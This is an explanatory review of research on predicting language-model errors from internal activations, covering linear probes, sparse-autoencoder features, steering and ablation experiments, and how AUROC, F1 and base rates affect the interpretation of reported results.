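# Predicting AI Model Failures from Internal Features

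## What does it mean to predict a model's failures from its internals?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it computes thousands of numbers that the user never sees. Predicting failures from internals means using those numbers to estimate whether the model's answer is wrong, without checking the answer against the truth. Some methods make this estimate after the model has finished writing, and others before it starts.

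Predicting failures from a model's internals is mostly of practical interest. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, observed that language models state false information confidently and compellingly. A person overseeing a model therefore learns little from its tone, and nobody can recheck everything it produces. If a system could reliably detect errors from the model's internal computation, it could flag a doubtful sentence for the reader or delete and replace it, both of which Azaria and Mitchell proposed. It could also pass the question to a stronger model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, routed mathematics problems among several models this way and matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost on one benchmark.

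An alarm also has to give an overseer information they can act on. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studies coding agents, which are models that edit and test software over many steps. It separates three causes of a failed run: the task is hard for most models, the model is weak, or this one attempt went badly. Retrying is worthwhile only if the attempt went badly. If the model is weak, the overseer needs a stronger one, and if the task is hard, they may need to give it to a person.

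Many papers report that a model's internals predict its errors. Others find that single features predict errors at close to chance, or that probes turn out to detect hard questions. One way to reconcile these findings is to say that models represent what they can do but not how they fail, but this claim, taken literally, has a logical problem that requires some background to explain.

### Hidden states and probes

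A language model is a stack of layers. At each token it holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds its own contribution to that vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the rule:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the token itself, $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and a final step converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Researchers also call hidden states activations. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell examined have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a question of 100 tokens yields 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers. The hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Researchers therefore often read the hidden state at the last token of the question, because it can contain information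 about the whole question.

A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors and outputs a prediction. The usual form is linear:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the total into a probability. The model stays frozen, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes, and training changes only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

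To train a probe, a researcher gives the model a few thousand questions with known answers, grades each reply as right or wrong, and stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The probe learns the weights that best separate the two groups, and the researcher then tests it on new questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues try many layers and several token positions just after the question, and pick the best by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data and scoring on the rest. They also add a penalty that keeps the weights small, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training set.

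Researchers also have to choose what counts as "wrong". They can grade a single answer that the model produces by always taking its most probable next token, or sample several answers at random and grade the most common one. They can also replace the yes-or-no label with a success rate, the share of repeated attempts at a question that the model gets right. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimate this rate from 50 attempts per question for their smaller models and 5 for the largest.

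When a probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about the label, but the model may not use that information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established. If a probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that looks for structure in hidden states without any. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original state from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and each feature has its own direction in activation space:

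$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(h) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

The rebuilt state is a sum of directions $d_i$, each weighted by how strongly its feature is active. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises total activity, which pushes the network to represent each state with few features. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

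Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 production model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and an average of fewer than 300 were active on each token. The team found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in code.

Two properties of the method matter for failure prediction. First, it rebuilds the hidden states imperfectly. Templeton and colleagues' networks accounted for at least 65% of the variation in them, and anyone who looks only at features will miss the rest. Second, a feature's activity cannot fall below zero, whereas a probe's score can move towards either success or failure.

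A feature's suggestive name is weak evidence that the feature predicts failures. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of features for lying, since knowing about lies differs from lying. Similarly, a feature for mistakes may respond to text about mistakes but not activate when the model makes one. SAE features also have no guaranteed advantage in prediction over simple linear baselines, which they did not consistently beat in a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues, cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026).

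### How to score a predictor

Suppose a predictor gives four answers a failure score between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Outcome | Failure score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 |
| B | succeeded | 0.6 |
| C | failed | 0.4 |
| D | succeeded | 0.2 |

To act on the scores, someone must pick a threshold. At 0.3, the predictor flags A, B and C. Precision is the share of flagged answers that failed, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of failures that the predictor flagged, here 2 of 2, or 1.0. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, here 0.80. It stays low if either precision or recall is low.

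AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success. With two failures and two successes there are four pairs to compare:

- A against B: 0.9 is above 0.6, correct.
- A against D: 0.9 is above 0.2, correct.
- C against B: 0.4 is below 0.6, wrong.
- C against D: 0.4 is above 0.2, correct.

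Three of the four pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Some of these measures change with the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong, even when the alarm itself stays the same. Take an alarm that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes. Among 1,000 answers of which half are wrong, it flags 400 failures and 100 successes, so its precision is 80%. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags 40 failures and 190 successes, and precision drops to 17%. *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), a guide for radiologists, who face the same problem with rare diseases, classes precision and F1 as dependent on the base rate and recall as independent of it. In the simulations of *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, AUROC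 stayed mostly flat, with small fluctuations at extremely low base rates. AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether a signal exists, while precision better shows an overseer what share of flagged answers would be real failures.

Hicks, Strümke and colleagues (2022) point out in *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* that F1 also depends on which class is called positive. In the example above, the threshold of 0.3 leaves only D as a predicted success. If success is the positive class, precision is 1.0, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, compared with an F1 of 0.80 when failure is the positive class.

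### When to read the state

A pre-answer probe reads the hidden state after the question and before the first answer token. That state can hold what the question is about, how hard such questions tend to be, and traces of whether the model has found a relevant fact, but not the outcome of later random choices. If the model samples its answer, every attempt at a question starts from the same state, so the probe can at best recover the success rate. If the model always takes its most probable token, the question does in principle determine the answer, but the probe would have to extract from one vector the result of a computation that has hardly begun.

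While a model is answering, its internal state also reflects the words it has already written. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, GPT-4 wrote "Pluto is the smallest", which is hard to finish correctly, and went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, which is false. Because the answer was sampled, no probe could have detected the model's commitment to that wording before the model made it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that uses probes to check intermediate steps in reasoning models.

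A probe applied after the answer can use the question, the full reply and whatever the model computed while writing it. Its task is therefore closer to grading the answer than to predicting whether the model will get it right. It can pick up signs of error that any careful reader would also see, and it runs too late to save the compute spent on a failed attempt. Comparing its AUROC with that of a pre-answer probe is therefore a poor way to tell which method is better.

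### Two early studies

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied predictions made both before and after a model answers. For predictions after the answer, they showed a model one of its own replies and asked it whether the reply was true. For predictions before the answer, they added a small output unit and trained it to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question; if 20 were right, the training set held 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They trained the whole model along with the new unit, so this was not a probe in the strict sense.

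Their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, the same predictor scored 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a test of story completion. The main objection to this result is that the predictor might have learned how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, they compared two models of equal size but different training data on the questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right. The gap suggests that P(IK) reflects what each particular model knows, but only slightly.

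A year later, Azaria and Mitchell read the hidden states of two models without changing the models. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and fed them to each model one at a time. They then trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to tell true statements from false ones on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Half the statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for the other. Asking the first model directly, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%.

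The classifier did worse on sentences that the model had written itself. On 245 of these, it reached 64% accuracy at the best layer, although its AUROC was 0.76. It ranked the sentences fairly well but called too many of them true, and a higher threshold raised accuracy to 71%. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts, that the classifier failed on negated statements after training on affirmative ones, so it had not learned to tell true statements from false ones in general.

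### Why a success signal is also a failure signal

A probe that predicts success well predicts failure equally well once its score is negated. In the table above, the score ranked failures above successes in three of the four pairs. The negated scores are −0.9 and −0.4 for the failures and −0.6 and −0.2 for the successes, so they rank successes above failures in the same three pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75 in both cases. The two AUROCs always match, because negation ranks the success higher in exactly the pairs where the failure originally scored higher.

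If someone flips a score's sign but still expects failures to rank highest, an AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.25. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, a study of gene activity, therefore takes the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC as the measure of how good a score is. Only an AUROC near 0.5 means that the score has no ranking power.

When answers are labeled only as right or wrong, a hidden state that encodes success also encodes failure. The claim that models encode capability but not failure must therefore mean something else, and there are four possible readings.

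The claim may be about which features an SAE's dictionary contains. Feature activations cannot be negative, so an SAE might have a feature that activates when the model is about to succeed but none that activates when it is about to fail. If a feature is active on 60% of successes and 10% of failures, for example, its inactivity predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.75. An engineer who searches the dictionary for an "error" feature would still find none, and would have no direction to inspect or suppress. Several groups have run that search, and their results are evidence about the dictionary and only indirectly about the model.

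The asymmetry may instead be a product of thresholds and base rates. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a clear case, though their asymmetry runs the opposite way. They identified features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that signal wrong and correct Python programs. The error feature had an F1 of 0.821 and the correctness feature 0.504, from which they infer that models encode incorrect code as an anomaly and have no matching representation of correct code. But both features have an AUROC of about 0.6. The published percentages fit a test set of 272 wrong programs and 116 correct ones. On such a set, the error feature, with a recall of 0.985 and a precision of 0.703, flags 381 of the 388 programs. The uneven base rate is enough to produce the whole contrast, because flagging every program would give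 an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the error feature, while calling every program correct would give 0.46.

A third possibility is that failures have too little in common. Azaria and Mitchell list three ways in which a model can come to state a falsehood. It may commit to a word that leaves no good continuation, it may split probability among many phrasings of the correct answer so that one wrong phrasing comes out ahead, or random sampling may pick a bad token. These errors need not leave the same trace in the model's internal state. States that precede successes might cluster together while those that precede failures scatter around them on all sides, in which case no single direction would separate the two groups well. A linear probe would then predict success and failure equally badly, so the sign flip would still hold. But the state might not encode the failure mode, meaning which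 kind of error is coming, and a binary probe could not show it even if it did. The failure mode has more than two possible values, so flipping the sign of a success prediction does not identify it.

The last possibility is that the hidden state describes the question rather than the attempt. Ashuach and colleagues divide a hidden state into public information, which any model could extract from the question, and private information, such as whether this model has managed to recall the relevant fact. Even private information can be the same for every attempt at a question. Shi and Assunção show how information about the question alone can predict failures. They imagine a model that succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, with the two kinds equally common. A score that reflects only whether a task is hard would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information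 about the attempt. If we pair a random failure with a random success, the failure comes from a hard task and the success from an easy one in 81% of pairs, and the score ranks these correctly. In another 18%, both come from the same kind of task and tie. Ties count as half, which adds 9 points and brings the total to 90%.

That figure is a pooled AUROC, computed over answers to many different questions. A within-question AUROC compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. The difficulty score gives every attempt at a question the same value, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Such a score arguably captures what the model can do, but nothing about why a particular answer failed. Most test sets can't be used to separate the two. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that when each question has only one attempt, within-question comparison is impossible, and difficulty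 alone could produce any pooled AUROC that a study reports.

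## Can a single internal feature tell that an answer will be wrong?

If one SAE feature reliably activated before wrong answers, an engineer could name it, monitor it and perhaps switch it off. Several groups have searched for such a feature, and most of them test their candidates in two ways. A prediction test checks whether the feature's activity separates wrong answers from right ones on new questions. An intervention test changes the feature while the model is running and checks whether the answers change. The two usual interventions are ablation, which removes the feature's contribution to the hidden state, and steering, which adds some amount $\alpha$ of the feature's direction:

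$$\text{ablation: } h' = h - f_i(h)\, d_i \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

A feature can pass one test and fail the other. A thermometer reading predicts illness, but cooling the thermometer cures nobody.

### The search for an error feature in code

Tahimic and Cheng gave Gemma 2 2B short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. The model wrote one program per exercise, always taking its most probable next token, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all three of its exercise's tests. The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They used 50% of the exercises to choose features, 10% to set thresholds, and 40% for testing.

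Their method follows Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who had looked for features of known and unknown names. For every feature at each of the model's 26 layers, Tahimic and Cheng computed a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{wrong}}/n_{\text{wrong}} + \sigma^2_{\text{right}}/n_{\text{right}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero activations, and $n$ is the number of programs in each group. The numerator measures how much more strongly the feature activates before wrong programs, and the denominator estimates how much that gap would vary by chance. The researchers chose the feature with the highest $t$ as the error feature, then swapped the groups in the formula to find the correctness feature. Before the search, they discarded every feature active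 on more than 2% of a sample of general text, because such features mostly respond to common patterns of language.

The error feature had a t-statistic of 5.68, and the correctness feature had one of 5.09. Either value would be overwhelming evidence if the feature had been picked in advance, but it is much weaker evidence when the feature was the highest scorer in a large search. Among 400,000 features unrelated to correctness, the largest t-statistic would be about 4.6 by chance. The formula also overstates the evidence for rarely active features, because it calculates the spread only from programs on which a feature is active but divides by the number of all programs.

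Performance on the held-out exercises is a better guide. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6 on them. With 272 wrong programs and 116 right ones, a score unrelated to correctness would typically have an AUROC within about 0.03 of 0.5, so both features probably do predict wrong answers, but only weakly.

### How flagging everything beats the error feature

Tahimic and Cheng's inference that the model detects errors but not validity rests on F1 scores, and flagging every program would slightly beat the error feature's F1. How high this baseline lies depends on the share $p$ of answers that are wrong. An alarm that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is

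$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Predicting that every answer is wrong gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the answers are wrong, 0.82 when 70% are, and 0.95 when 90% are. Gemma 2 2B failed 70.1% of the exercises. With that failure rate and the published precision and recall, one can calculate what share of the correct and incorrect answers each feature flagged.

| | Error feature | Correctness feature |
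|---|---|---|
| Programs flagged | 381 of 388 | 265 of 388 |
| Flagged rightly | 268 of 272 wrong programs (98.5%) | 96 of 116 right programs (82.8%) |
| Flagged by mistake | 113 of 116 right programs (97.4%) | 169 of 272 wrong programs (62.1%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 1.1 points | 20.6 points |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.504 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.824 | 0.460 |

The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is zero for any alarm that ignores the program and 100 points for a perfect one, and it does not depend on the base rate. This measure reverses the asymmetry, because at the chosen thresholds the correctness feature separates right programs from wrong ones much better than the error feature, which hardly separates them. The order of the F1 scores would also reverse for a model that got 70% of the exercises right, if both features kept their hit rates and false-alarm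 rates. The error feature's F1 would fall to 0.46 and the correctness feature's would rise to 0.79.

The two features have about the same AUROC and their thresholds happen to sit at different points, so the results don't show that the model represents correctness better than error. An AUROC of 0.6 guarantees that some threshold would give a gap of at least 10 points, so the error feature's threshold loses most of the feature's limited predictive value. Tuning a threshold for F1 has this effect when most answers are wrong, because flagging nearly every answer already gives a high F1.

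The same baseline also accounts for the error feature's F1 of 0.772 on the chat version of the model. Tahimic and Cheng took this score as a sign that the mechanism survives further training, but the chat model passed 38.4% of the exercises, so flagging every answer as wrong would have scored 0.762.

Tahimic and Cheng also raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model pick less probable tokens more often. Between temperatures of 0 and 1.4, the error feature's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. They attribute this to anomalies staying detectable however random the sampling is. But the feature cannot respond to anomalies in a program, since it is computed from the hidden state before the program exists. That state is identical at every temperature, so each exercise keeps its score and only the outcomes change. If the threshold stayed fixed, the feature flagged the same exercises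 every time, and an F1 of 0.986 requires that roughly 95% to 99% of the programs were wrong. Tahimic and Cheng give no pass rates by temperature, but a failure rate that high is plausible for a small model at high temperature. It would also explain why the correctness feature got worse over the same range, as correct programs became rare.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest using the error feature to flag programs for a developer to review. At their threshold, the developer would review 381 of the 388 programs, and four of the seven unreviewed programs would be wrong.

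### What steering does to the code

Tahimic and Cheng chose different features for their interventions, using a separation score, which is the share of right programs on which a feature is active minus the share of wrong ones. The best feature for correctness scored 0.221. Adding 29 times its direction to the hidden state fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. In one success, the original program was supposed to count each letter in a string but returned zero for all of them, and the steered version counted them correctly.

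These percentages mean that steering fixed 11 programs in the test set and broke 17, reducing the number of correct programs from 116 to 110. Tahimic and Cheng therefore recommend steering only when the error feature predicts a failure. This would make little difference, because the feature also predicts failure for 113 of the 116 programs that were correct without steering, so only three of them would be left unsteered.

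They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write in the correctness direction. This broke 83.6% of the previously correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated control feature. The damaged model mostly produced comments or empty strings, so the direction matters for writing any code rather than specifically for distinguishing correct code from incorrect code.

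The matching "incorrect" feature did worse. Strong steering with it made the model repeat the digit 8. Removing it from the weights fixed 2.2% of the wrong programs, while removing an irrelevant control feature fixed 5.5%. If the "incorrect" feature caused errors, removing it should have fixed more programs than removing the control.

These results may be due more to the choice of a single SAE feature than to a general limit. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* describes steering along one correctness axis in the hidden state of two small Qwen2.5-Coder programming models. Steering forwards raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 15.6% in one model and 11.0% in the other, and steering backwards lowered it by up to 12.9% and 11.7%. The models, the tests and the method for finding the direction all differ from Tahimic and Cheng's,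 so it is unclear which difference produced the larger gains.

### A failure feature that was really a word

A single feature can score far above 0.6 and still be of little use for predicting failure. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on a task simple enough to check by hand. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". They generated 300 such prompts from templates, varying the names, the place and the object, and the model failed on 61.

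They then took an SAE with 24,576 features from the model's eighth layer and compared each feature's activity on failures and successes. After a correction for the number of tests, 146 features differed significantly. The strongest, feature 17,491, was on average 56 times more active on failures than on successes. Used alone as a failure score, it reached an AUROC of 0.839. Its automatically generated label described encryption and security keys.

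The feature was active on 45 prompts, and the model failed 42 of them. "The keys", one of the eight objects in the templates, also appears in 45 prompts, and the model failed 42 of those. It failed 19 of the 255 prompts without "the keys". A text search for "keys" would therefore have an AUROC of 0.838, practically the same as the feature's, without access to the model.

A causal explanation is still possible, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first believed one. The word might activate a concept from cryptography, which then disrupts the model's tracking of who gave what to whom. They ran three checks on this idea.

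- **Ablation.** They removed the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level of the other prompts. It went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is a change from three correct answers to two.
- **Comparison with the raw hidden state.** A linear classifier on the 768 numbers of the hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.929, and one on the 100 strongest features reached 0.927. Using all 24,576 features gave 0.933.
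- **Repetition.** They generated the prompts afresh with four other random seeds. The model kept failing on "the keys", between 75% and 93% of the time, but feature 17,491 came out on top only in the original run.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave open several explanations for the failed ablation. The damage may happen before layer eight, in which case the feature only indicates that the word is present. The damage may also come from many features acting together. This second explanation fits another of their results, in which a classifier using the ten strongest features did no better than one using only the strongest. That result suggests that all ten carry the same information about the word.

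The hidden state does contain information beyond the keyword. A score that ranked every "keys" prompt above all the others would still need an AUROC of about 0.8 on the remaining 255 prompts to reach 0.929 overall. This estimate is rough because those prompts include only 19 failures. No single feature stands out as the source of the additional information. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the feature search without the "keys" prompts, five features passed the significance test instead of 146.

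They also found a feature that was more active on successes, labeled "providing opportunities, granting, or offering something to others". It responds to words such as "to" and "unto", which end the kind of sentence the model must complete in this task. Its link to the task is clearer than the failure feature's, but its effect was only about a third as large, and the researchers do not emphasize it.

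### Features for not knowing

Some features respond when a model lacks information about an entity, which makes them more promising for predicting errors than features that respond to a stray word. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. Some features were active almost exclusively on one of the two groups at the last token of the entity's name, and this held across all four types of entity. The best "unknown" feature activated on the made-up athlete Wilson Brown and on altered titles such as the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

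Steering with these features strongly affected the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse to answer almost every question, including where LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction to a question about Wilson Brown made the model invent a baseball career and a date of birth for him. The "unknown" direction also reduced the attention to the name that later layers normally use to extract the requested fact.

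These experiments show that single features can influence whether a model tries to answer. To find features that predict whether an attempted answer will be wrong, Ferrando and colleagues removed all refusals and ran a second search at the tokens just before the answer begins, using the chat version of the older Gemma 2B. They ranked features by the t-statistic for the difference in activation between right and wrong answers, and required that difference to hold across types of entity. The top-ranked feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 and an F1 of 0.72. On ordinary web text, it activated on statements that the reasons for a shooting were unknown or that a patient's condition had not been disclosed.

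An F1 of 0.72 is hard to interpret, since flagging every answer as wrong would achieve it if 56% of them were wrong. The AUROC is more informative, and it is clearly better than what Tahimic and Cheng found for code, but the choice of questions may explain much of it. The test mixes famous entities with obscure ones, so a feature that reflects how obscure a name is would do well at ranking wrong answers above right ones, even if it contained no information about the particular answer.

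### Separating doubt from error

A feature for doubt predicts errors because models are more often wrong when they are unsure. It misses confident errors, where the model gives a wrong answer high probability. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether some features respond to error itself. They ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They used half of the questions to find features and the other half to test them.

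On a multiple-choice question, the model's doubt is easy to measure. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to option $i$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i$$

is zero when all the probability lies on one option and highest when the model spreads it evenly. Patel and colleagues called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and set the middle half aside. Crossing this with correctness gives four groups.

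| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | A | B |
| **Uncertain** | C | D |

To find features of uncertainty, they compared group C with group A. Both groups contain only right answers, so correctness cannot explain a difference in activity. To find features of incorrectness, they compared group B with group A, which both contain confident answers. They kept a feature if it was significantly more active in C or in B than in A. They called a feature "pure uncertainty" if it passed only the first comparison, "pure incorrectness" if it passed only the second, and "confounded" if it passed both. In Llama they found 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded features. They found several times more of each in Gemma.

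The researchers then suppressed features by setting their activity to zero at the last token of the prompt. Pure uncertainty features had a large effect on accuracy. In Llama's last layers, suppressing a single one lowered it by up to 10.2 percentage points. Suppressing pure incorrectness features had almost no effect. Of the 137 tested in Llama, 68% left accuracy practically unchanged, and the average loss was 0.03 points. In Gemma the average loss was 0.01 points. Pure incorrectness features were also useless for prediction, as classifiers trained on their activity stayed near chance at every layer.

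Patel and colleagues conclude that models contain features that reliably track errors but play no part in producing the answer. "Reliably" seems too strong, since prediction was near chance. With well over a thousand confident questions in the comparison, even a tiny difference in average activity can be statistically significant without helping to judge a single answer.

Many of the features may not reflect a real difference. The researchers tested thousands of features at a 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Llama's SAEs contain about a million features in total. If only 5,000 to 10,000 of them were active often enough to test, chance alone could produce 255 apparent incorrectness features. A feature selected by chance would then be inert simply because it is unrelated to incorrectness.

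The "pure incorrectness" category also depends heavily on where the line between confident and uncertain falls. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median instead of using the outer quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept their label, compared with 90.2% of the confounded ones. Most of the others became confounded. This is evidence against pure noise, but it suggests that many "pure" features were weakly related to doubt and had missed the significance threshold in the smaller sample. Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter cut isolates the cleanest features, so the threshold cannot explain the lack of effect. Either way, the search found no usable feature for error that was separate from doubt.

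Patel and colleagues kept only features that were more active on wrong or uncertain answers, so they could not have found a feature for success. Their results bear only on whether models represent failure, and therefore cannot support the claim that models represent capability but not failure.

The confounded features were the ones that helped predict correctness. A classifier using three of them, at layer 18 of Llama, had an AUROC of 0.787. If the model answered only the 53% of questions that the classifier rated it most likely to get right, its accuracy would rise from 62% to 81%. But the entropy of the model's answer, computed from its output probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.805, so an abstention rule based on entropy should do about as well without an SAE.

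Suppressing confounded features also gave the study's only improvement in accuracy. Patel and colleagues first excluded features that did harm when suppressed individually, which left 55 in Llama. Suppressing all 55 together raised accuracy on the held-out questions from 61.9% to 63.0%, while suppressing random features chosen by the same procedure had no effect. Average entropy fell by 75%, meaning the model became much more confident. About 37% of its answers were still wrong, and it presumably now gave many of them with high probability. For an overseer who relies on the model's uncertainty as a warning, the small gain in accuracy would not make up for this.

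### Why a predictive feature can do nothing when removed

A feature can predict errors even when removing it would not fix them, because features that rise and fall together on natural prompts can affect the answer differently. Suppose that two features, $a$ and $b$, always have the same activity on natural prompts, and that the model's score for the right answer falls as they rise. The score could be $-a$, $-b$, or $a - 2b$. These formulas give identical results on natural prompts, so both features predict errors equally well whichever formula is correct. But removing $a$ would raise the score if the formula is $-a$, leave it unchanged if it is $-b$, and lower it if it is $a - 2b$. It is impossible to determine which would happen from natural prompts alone, however many are tested.

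Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Any score that depends only on observed activations and outputs, including correlations, t-statistics and probe weights, leaves the effect of an intervention undetermined if the intervention moves the hidden state in a direction that the observed prompts do not cover. What does determine the effect, at least for small changes, is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the hidden state changes. If $\Delta(H)$ is the edit to the hidden state $H$ and $F$ is the output, the average first-order effect is

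$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Researchers can compute it by running the model backwards once per prompt.

They compared the two kinds of evidence on simple factual completions in four combinations of models and SAEs. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less probable in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe was correct in only 17% to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for features that are active elsewhere. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

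The "keys" feature fits this pattern, since at least nine others rose and fell with it. Even if ablating a feature changes nothing, the model may still represent the coming error, either in a form that later layers don't use or across several features at once.

### Do selected features beat random ones?

Any large set of features will contain some that predict errors and some that change answers when edited. A fair test of a selection method therefore compares the features it picks with random ones. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, did this for two small Gemma 3 models (1 and 4 billion parameters) on eight multiple-choice datasets. They presented each question with three prompt templates and several orders of the answer options, for a total of about 1.5 million prompts.

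The variations let the researchers filter out features that respond to the format of a question, such as one that is more active whenever the right answer is labeled A. They scored every feature for its dependence on the answer letter, the template, the order of the options and the topic or wording of the text. They then converted each score to a percentile among all tested features and rejected any feature whose highest percentile exceeded 80. This rule is strict because percentiles are relative. If the four scores were independent, 59% of features would fail, however little they depended on any of these factors. Together with requirements on how often a feature is active and how consistently it predicts errors, the filter reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. The researchers kept the 300 with the best predictive record, then chose the 55 whose directions were most clearly related to the choice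 between the right answer and the strongest wrong one.

As a group, SAE features predicted errors. Classifiers using up to 1,000 features from the last token of the prompt had an average AUROC of 0.715, ranging from 0.63 on FEVER, a fact-checking test, to 0.865 on HaluEval QA, which tests whether the model can tell a supported answer from an invented one. Using only the tokens of the question, before the answer options, gave an AUROC of 0.569.

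Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one feature at a time. They made five edits per prompt: setting the feature to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The following counts combine edits to the question and to the answer options.

| | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Wrong answer became right | 35 | 8 |
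| Right answer became wrong | 36 | 13 |
| Wrong answer became another wrong answer | 31 | 13 |
| Pairs of one feature and one prompt | 8,256 | 5,709 |
| Pairs with at least one correction | 14 | 8 |

Editing selected features corrected 0.189% of the answers that were initially wrong, and editing random features corrected 0.058%. The researchers estimate the difference at 0.132 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.257, and conclude that the selected features have more causal influence. The effect is small in absolute terms, since selected features produced only about one correction in 530 attempts. Several of the 35 corrections also come from the same feature and prompt under different edits. When each feature-prompt pair is counted once, the gap narrows, with corrections in 0.17% of cases for selected features and 0.14% for random ones.

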